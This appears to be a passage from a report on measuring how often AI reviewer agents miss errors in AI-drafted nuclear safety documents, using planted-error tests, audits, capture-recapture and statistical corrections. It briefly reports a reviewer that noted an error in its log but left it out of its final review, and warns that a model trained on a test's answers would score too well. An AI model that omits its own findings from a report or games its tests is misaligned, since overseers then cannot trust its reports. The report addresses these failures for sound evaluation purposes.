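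Reviews by language models are much harder to repeat. The Microsoft tool at Idaho had no version number, so Sinha Roy and colleagues could identify it only by the date they copied its code, 23 January 2026. They also warn that even the same model and prompt can produce different text.

Small changes to the settings visibly changed the draft in that study. The tool normally cut source documents into passages of 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). At 2,400 tokens, the draft repeated its account of the reactor building almost word for word. When neighbouring passages no longer overlapped, the draft tended to omit structures that should have come later in the section. A reviewer agent that searches the same way could miss evidence for the same reasons, so the record should include its retrieval settings.

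| Record | What to keep | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact versions of the generator, the reviewer and the search model | Nobody can tell which model passed a chapter |
| Settings | Instructions, retrieval settings, tools and time limits | A second review searches differently without anyone knowing |
| Sources | Revision number and hash of every document, including the draft | The company submits a different version from the one reviewed |
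| Logs | Passages retrieved, every verdict and any unfinished runs | A pass on the fifth attempt looks like a pass on the first |

With these records, an auditor can repeat the text searches, database comparisons and recalculations years later and expect the same results. The language model may give a different verdict when rerun, or its developer may have withdrawn it, so the original output has to stay on file.

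In a newsletter essay, fissionstack asks what should happen if the logging fails. A company could borrow the stop-work rule from nuclear material accountancy by treating any statement without a complete log as unreviewed and checking it again before submission.

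## Measuring how much a reviewer misses

Before relying on a reviewer agent, a company should estimate the agent's false acceptance rate for the kinds of errors the generator actually makes. The company can plant errors in a document and count how many the agent finds. It can have experts check a random sample of the statements the agent passed. It can also compare the agent's findings with those of a person who reviewed the same draft.

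### Planted errors

Suppose testers plant 50 errors in a safety report and the reviewer finds 45. It missed 10%, but with only 50 errors the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from roughly 3% to 22%. If it missed 20 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

The interval allows for chance but not for differences between planted errors and the generator's own. If a reviewer misses 10% of planted errors, its odds of missing one are 1 to 9. Jin and colleagues found in VeriMap that models' odds of missing their own errors were 2.32 to 8.53 times their odds of missing other models' errors. Multiplying the 1 to 9 odds by the lowest and highest of these ratios gives miss rates of about 20% and 49%. This is only an illustration, because the ratios come from small models and medical images, and they don't compare a model's own errors with planted ones.

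There is also some direct evidence that planted errors are easier to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI review systems on real mistakes and on contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. Every system did worse on the real mistakes.

Good planted errors are hard to make. Litvak had to discard a first set because the models found the errors too easily, and made harder ones partly by deleting text. Some planted errors also turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* audited 40 of its planted errors and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. At that rate, about nine of the 50 in the safety report would be doubtful, and the reviewer's five "misses" could all be among them. Someone who knows the facility should check each planted error before the test.

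The number of errors per document also matters, because a reviewer that keeps finding errors may look harder for more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a sensible design, with three altered copies of each paper and only four errors in each copy. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each of three levels, from subtle to blatant.

Testers should count an error as caught only if it appears in the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system listed the planted error as a weakness in 27% of the papers. In some of the failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

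The best test material is the generator's own mistakes. Experts can have the generator draft chapters about a plant they know well, mark every error, and then run the reviewer on the same text. This takes a lot of expert time. If 5% of statements are wrong, the experts have to check about 1,000 to find 50 errors, and if 1% are wrong, about 5,000. Using drafts that experts have already corrected takes less work. The Idaho chapter, with its wrong leak limit, would make a good test case.

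### Auditing what the reviewer passed

In an audit, an expert checks a random sample of the statements the reviewer accepted in a real document. Suppose the reviewer accepted 3,000 statements, and the expert checks 300 of them and finds no errors. If 1% of the accepted statements were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The expert can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 30 errors in the 3,000 statements.

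If the expert finds no errors, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of statements checked. The expert would have to check all 3,000 statements to get the limit down to 0.1%. If the expert finds one error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 47 errors.

An audit measures how many errors remain, and the company needs one more number to work out the false acceptance rate:

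false acceptance rate = wrong statements passed ÷ (wrong statements passed + wrong statements flagged)

If the reviewer had correctly flagged 60 errors and 30 remained, it accepted 30 of 90 errors, or a third. If none remained, it accepted none. A clean audit of 300 statements is consistent with both cases, so it can suggest that the document has few remaining errors while revealing little about what share of errors the reviewer misses.

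The expert can also miss errors. If the expert overlooks a fifth of them, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. To avoid anchoring on the draft, the expert should look up each value in the source documents before reading the statement. Omissions need a separate audit, in which the expert could check the draft against a sample from an independently prepared list of hazards and required topics.

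### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate the number of errors in a draft.

Suppose a person finds 20 errors and the AI, working separately, finds 30. Fifteen errors are on both lists. The AI found 15 of the person's 20, or 75%. If it found 75% of all the errors, its 30 imply a total of 40:

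estimated total = person's errors × AI's errors ÷ errors found by both = 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40

Together the reviewers found 35 different errors out of an estimated 40, so about five remain. The AI missed an estimated 10 of the 40, or 25%. Chance alone could put the true total as high as about 46.

The calculation assumes that the AI is as likely to find an error the person missed as one the person found. In practice, both will tend to find the easy errors. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

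The estimate can be far off. As an extreme example, suppose the draft actually contains 100 errors, 20 easy and 80 hard.

| | Person finds | AI finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy errors | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) | 14.4 |
| 80 hard errors | 4 (5%) | 12 (15%) | 0.6 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 15 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 40 errors, which implies that the AI missed 25% of them. But there are 100 errors, and the AI missed 70%.

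Some errors may be too hard for any reviewer to catch. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 26% of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 AI judges. Comparing the judges' lists of errors would give little hint that the missed ones existed.

The estimate can also be too high if the person and the AI are good at finding different kinds of error, because their findings will then overlap very little. False alarms and duplicate descriptions of one error distort the counts, so someone has to confirm and match the findings before counting them. The method is still useful as a warning, because a low overlap between two good reviewers suggests that many errors remain, although a high overlap is weaker evidence that few remain.

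### Accuracy, agreement and consequence

Average accuracy can make a poor reviewer look good. About 7.5% of the comments in Jain and colleagues' data were invalid. On that data, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted every comment.

Agreement with another model is no better as a measure, because two reviewers that pass every statement agree perfectly, however many errors they miss. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI judges often share influences, such as a bias toward long answers, so averaging their scores or taking a majority vote can amplify a mistake. A consistency check can prove that some shared errors exist, but it cannot show how many others there are.

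Zhao and colleagues' own method tries to separate true quality from these shared influences without an answer key. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 public benchmarks. By default, it assumes that quality is the strongest thing the judges' scores have in common. That assumption could fail for a safety report if every reviewer misreads the same kind of paragraph. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption may not hold, but this again requires experts.

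In a single miss rate, a wrong page number also counts as much as a wrong safety limit. Suppose that 40 of the 50 planted errors were minor and the reviewer found all of them. The other ten concerned safety limits, and it found only five. Its overall miss rate is 10%, but it missed half of the serious errors. With only ten serious errors, the 95% confidence interval for that 50% miss rate runs from about 19% to 81%, so a test should include many more serious errors than a typical draft contains.

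The company should report a separate miss rate for each class of error, because a combined rate depends heavily on how the classes are weighted, and engineers may reasonably disagree about the weights. For example, giving a serious error 20 times the weight of a minor one would raise this reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 42%.

Weighting by consequence can also make a system look better, sometimes fairly. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, for example, discounted mismatches that were only in wording. The company should define the severity classes before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to call its reviewer's misses minor. Confusing a safety limit with an operating range belongs in the serious class. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the distinction is significant both technically and for regulation.

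### Correcting scores with a small expert sample

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate what share of a draft is correct by combining a small expert-labelled sample with an AI judge's verdicts on the rest.

Let θ be the share of statements that are right, q₁ the share of right statements the reviewer accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong statements it rejects. The reviewer's pass rate is then:

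pass rate = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

θ = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a reviewer passes 94% of 3,000 statements, and the expert sample indicates that it accepts 98% of right statements and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Then θ, the share of statements that are right, is 0.74 ÷ 0.78, or about 94.9%. About 154 statements are wrong, and the reviewer has accepted a fifth of those, or about 31, though the calculation does not show which ones.

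The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong statements equally often. When J is small, the estimate becomes unstable. For example, if a reviewer passes 95% of all statements, accepts 96% of right ones and rejects only 25% of wrong ones, the formula gives θ as 95%. If the reviewer really accepts 98% of right statements, θ falls to 87%. If the expert sample gives that rate as 94%, θ comes out at 105%, which is impossible.

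This problem is worse for safety documents because errors in them should be rare. If the error rate is 5%, a random sample of 400 statements contains only about 20 wrong ones, and q₀ is estimated from only those 20. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) warns that the estimator's confidence intervals can be wide when the labelled sample is small or contains few examples of one class.

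An alternative called PPI++ starts with the share of correct statements in the expert sample, then adjusts it according to the difference between the reviewer's pass rates on the whole draft and on the sample. If the reviewer is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mainly on the experts' labels. This is safer but may save little expert labelling. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared AI scores with workers' own ratings, found that the AI scores added only a little precision to the human ratings.

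A labelled sample can also mislead when a company reuses it for a different generator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges grade two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single labelled sample put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

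The correction failed because both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. PPI++, with a separate labelled sample for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing q₀, q₁ and J with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low. A reviewer agent's error rates measured on one generator's drafts may be wrong for the next generator's.

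The sample also has to resemble the material under review. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that learns how a judge's graded scores relate to expert labels. Its confidence intervals were about nine times narrower than those from the Rogan-Gladen method. But when the share of good answers in the sample differed from the share in the test set, the new method's estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen's stayed within one point.

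Jain and colleagues' statistical correction was off by up to 15.8 percentage points without any labelled data, but a single labelled set made it as good as the best voting rule. Labelling five sets of short comments about student programs took an estimated 200 hours. Labelling a safety report would require scarcer experts and probably more time per statement.

### DOE's "confidence grade"

The Department of Energy promised a benchmarking rubric for Gordian but did not say what the rubric would measure, who would do the scoring or what a good grade would mean. As described, the grade applies to the generator. A good grade would suggest that fewer errors reach the reviewer, but the company would still need to know how many of those errors the reviewer misses.

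The rubric in the Idaho case study shows the risk of using a single grade. Sinha Roy and colleagues averaged their four scores, so a draft with top marks for terminology, completeness and citations but the lowest mark for factual correctness would get 4 out of 5. The rubric defines that grade as "good" with "minor gaps".

Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for judging AI on nuclear documents, and they recommend a new metric that covers invented content, the quality of the technical writing and the ability to link statements to the right sources. Idaho is also working with Atomic Canyon on separate benchmarks for AI systems that retrieve public nuclear documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Both would be useful, but neither would measure how often a reviewer accepts the generator's errors.

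An informative grade would read more like a test report. In a hypothetical report, experts check 1,000 statements drafted by a named version of Gordian and find 50 errors, 20 of them serious. A named version of the reviewer accepts 12 of the 50 errors (24%, with an interval of 13% to 38%), including 9 of the 20 serious ones (45%, interval 23% to 68%). It also wrongly flags 30 of the 950 correct statements.

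The report would need to give the results for omissions separately, describe the plants and documents in the test, and explain how the experts determined the right answers. An NRC reviewer could then decide how much weight to give a pass. Without these details, a letter grade or a score of 95% would be almost impossible to interpret, and readers might mistake it for the probability that the document is correct.

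### When to test again

The false acceptance rate is specific to one generator and reviewer, so a company should repeat the full test when it replaces either model, makes a major change to either system's instructions, or moves to a new type of reactor or document. A new generator may make errors that the old reviewer cannot detect, even if it makes fewer errors overall. Such changes will be frequent. At Idaho, GPT-5.1 was due to replace the tested model about a month after the case study came out.

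Smaller changes to a model may need less testing. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) set out a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for choosing tests at each stage of a language model's life, including requalification after deployment and long-term tracking of performance drift. They suggest that a limited set of tests may be enough to check that a minor update has not made an established model worse. That seems reasonable for a minor correction to the software, but a developer calling an update minor is not evidence that the model still catches the same errors.

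Providers make some updates without notice. Litvak found that several of the model names in the peer-review test were aliases, which providers can point to a new version at any time, and that the two commercial review tools showed no version number. A company should use a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, it should retest the reviewer on a standard set of errors, both on a schedule and before each important submission. It should also keep that set private, because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

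A short retest can detect only large changes. Suppose it uses 50 planted errors, and the updated reviewer misses the five that the old version missed plus five more. The miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but if the two versions were equally good, all five of their disagreements would still favor the same version about one time in 16. The company should treat such a result as a reason to run the full test.
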